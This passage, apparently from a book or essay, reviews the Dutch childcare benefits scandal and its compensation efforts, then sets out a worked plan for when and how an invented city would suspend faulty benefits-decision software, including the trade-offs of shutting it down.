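| 2014 | The agency stopped payments to about 300 parents who used one childminding agency | Parents did not know what they had done wrong |
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the agency, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents | Managers did not follow her advice |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticised the agency and called for compensation | The finding was public, but most parents waited years |
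| October 2019 | The Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law | It had upheld that reading for years |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* | It found fault with the agency, ministers, parliament and the courts |
| January 2021 | The government resigned | Prosecutors declined to prosecute the Tax Administration |
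| December 2021 | The data protection authority fined the agency €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data | The Tax Administration |
| February 2024 | A second parliamentary inquiry reported | It again criticised all three branches of the state |

The first failure was in explainability. Parents often could not find out which document was missing or why the agency suspected them, and staff could not see why the model had flagged a file. Unlike the Australian officials who kept any mention of averaging out of the cabinet proposal, the agency had to answer to courts. But for years the courts accepted its interpretation of the law.

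By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. It has since struggled to pay the right people and to pay them quickly. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, which would amount to at least €600 million in compensation. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for genuine victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money.

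The government reported in September that it had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. One of the foundations handling these claims completes about 300 a month and needs to reach 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). At the current pace, the implied backlog of around 10,000 claims would last until mid-2029. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary trying to speed up the work, gave advice in 2017 that could have made much of it unnecessary.

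The Australian settlement handles the same trade-off better. A small fixed payment based on the government's own records can be made quickly, and a mistaken one costs little. The Dutch minimum payment was large enough to help a family in serious debt, but each payment to someone wrongly recognised was expensive.

Money also cannot repair everything, since some affected families lost custody of their children. In September, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the government would not, for now, re-examine all those files, although it had promised to. According to the parliamentary questions in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable in November 2026 for harm to the children of one affected parent. If other courts follow that ruling, the state may owe compensation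 to many more people.

### A written plan for stopping

Baeza-Yates and Matthews ask for a written plan to repair a faulty system and to suspend or end its use, but they do not say how serious a fault must be, who decides, or what happens to people in the meantime. A useful plan has to answer all three questions, preferably before launch.

Northmoor, an invented city, uses software to decide 100,000 housing-benefit claims a year. Each month, staff outside the benefits department recheck 400 random decisions against the original documents. The city's plan might contain these conditions:

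| Trigger | What stops | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 of the 400 decisions wrongly deny or reduce benefit | All automated refusals and cuts | The city's chief auditor, within two working days |
| A tribunal or the city's lawyers conclude that a rule is unlawful | Every use of the rule, and collection of any debt based on it | The chief legal officer, the same day |
| Reviewers uphold three complaints with the same cause | Automated decisions on all cases that share the cause | The head of reviews, within five working days |
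| More than 4 of the 400 decisions lack a complete record | All automated refusals and cuts | The chief auditor, within two working days |
| The same fault returns within a year of its repair | The whole system, permanently | The city council, at its next meeting |

The benefits director is not in the last column because the director's budget depends on the system's savings. The director can propose a repair, but only the chief auditor can approve a restart, after testing the new version on the cases the old one got wrong.

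The threshold of ten is a compromise. If the true error rate is 1 percent, chance alone would trigger a suspension in fewer than 1 percent of months. At a rate of 4 percent, the check would catch the problem in about 96 percent of months. At 2 percent, it would do so in only about 28 percent of months, though it would have about an 86 percent chance of catching the problem at least once in six months. A larger sample would find moderate faults sooner but take more staff time.

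During a suspension, existing recipients keep their last verified amount. The software continues to approve new claims, and caseworkers decide the ones it would have refused or cut. If a decision takes longer than two weeks, the city makes a provisional payment, which it reclaims only if the claimant lied. Staff also search past decisions for the same fault and write to everyone affected without waiting for complaints.

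### When stopping does harm

A shutdown can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. If Northmoor switched off its software completely and caseworkers then took six weeks to process each claim, about 11,500 people would be waiting at any time. A system with a 2 percent error rate would decide about 230 claims wrongly in those six weeks. Fifty people would wait for each person spared a wrong decision, and some of those waiting might lose their homes. The caseworkers could also make more mistakes than the software did.

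This is a strong argument against switching everything off at the first error, but a much weaker one against a partial suspension. If the software refuses or cuts one claim in five, caseworkers have to handle about 385 claims a week. At 15 claims a day each, that takes five or six people, compared with about 26 for all the claims. The other four-fifths of claimants notice no change. The city should also run its monthly check on the caseworkers' decisions, so it can compare them with the software's.

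The objection to stopping a faulty system had almost no force in the case of Robodebt, because people did not depend on the debt notices for food or rent. Stopping the notices would have cost the government revenue that it expected but had no right to collect. The Dutch agency, by contrast, stopped payments that families relied on while it investigated those families, and kept its own procedures running.

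A hospital cannot always divide a system this way. If it suspends a triage tool, nurses must immediately assess every patient themselves, and they may be out of practice, like the pilots of Air France flight 447. The hospital could schedule regular shifts without the tool and record how long patients wait and how often nurses misjudge urgency. Managers would then know how a suspension would affect waiting times and errors before ordering one.
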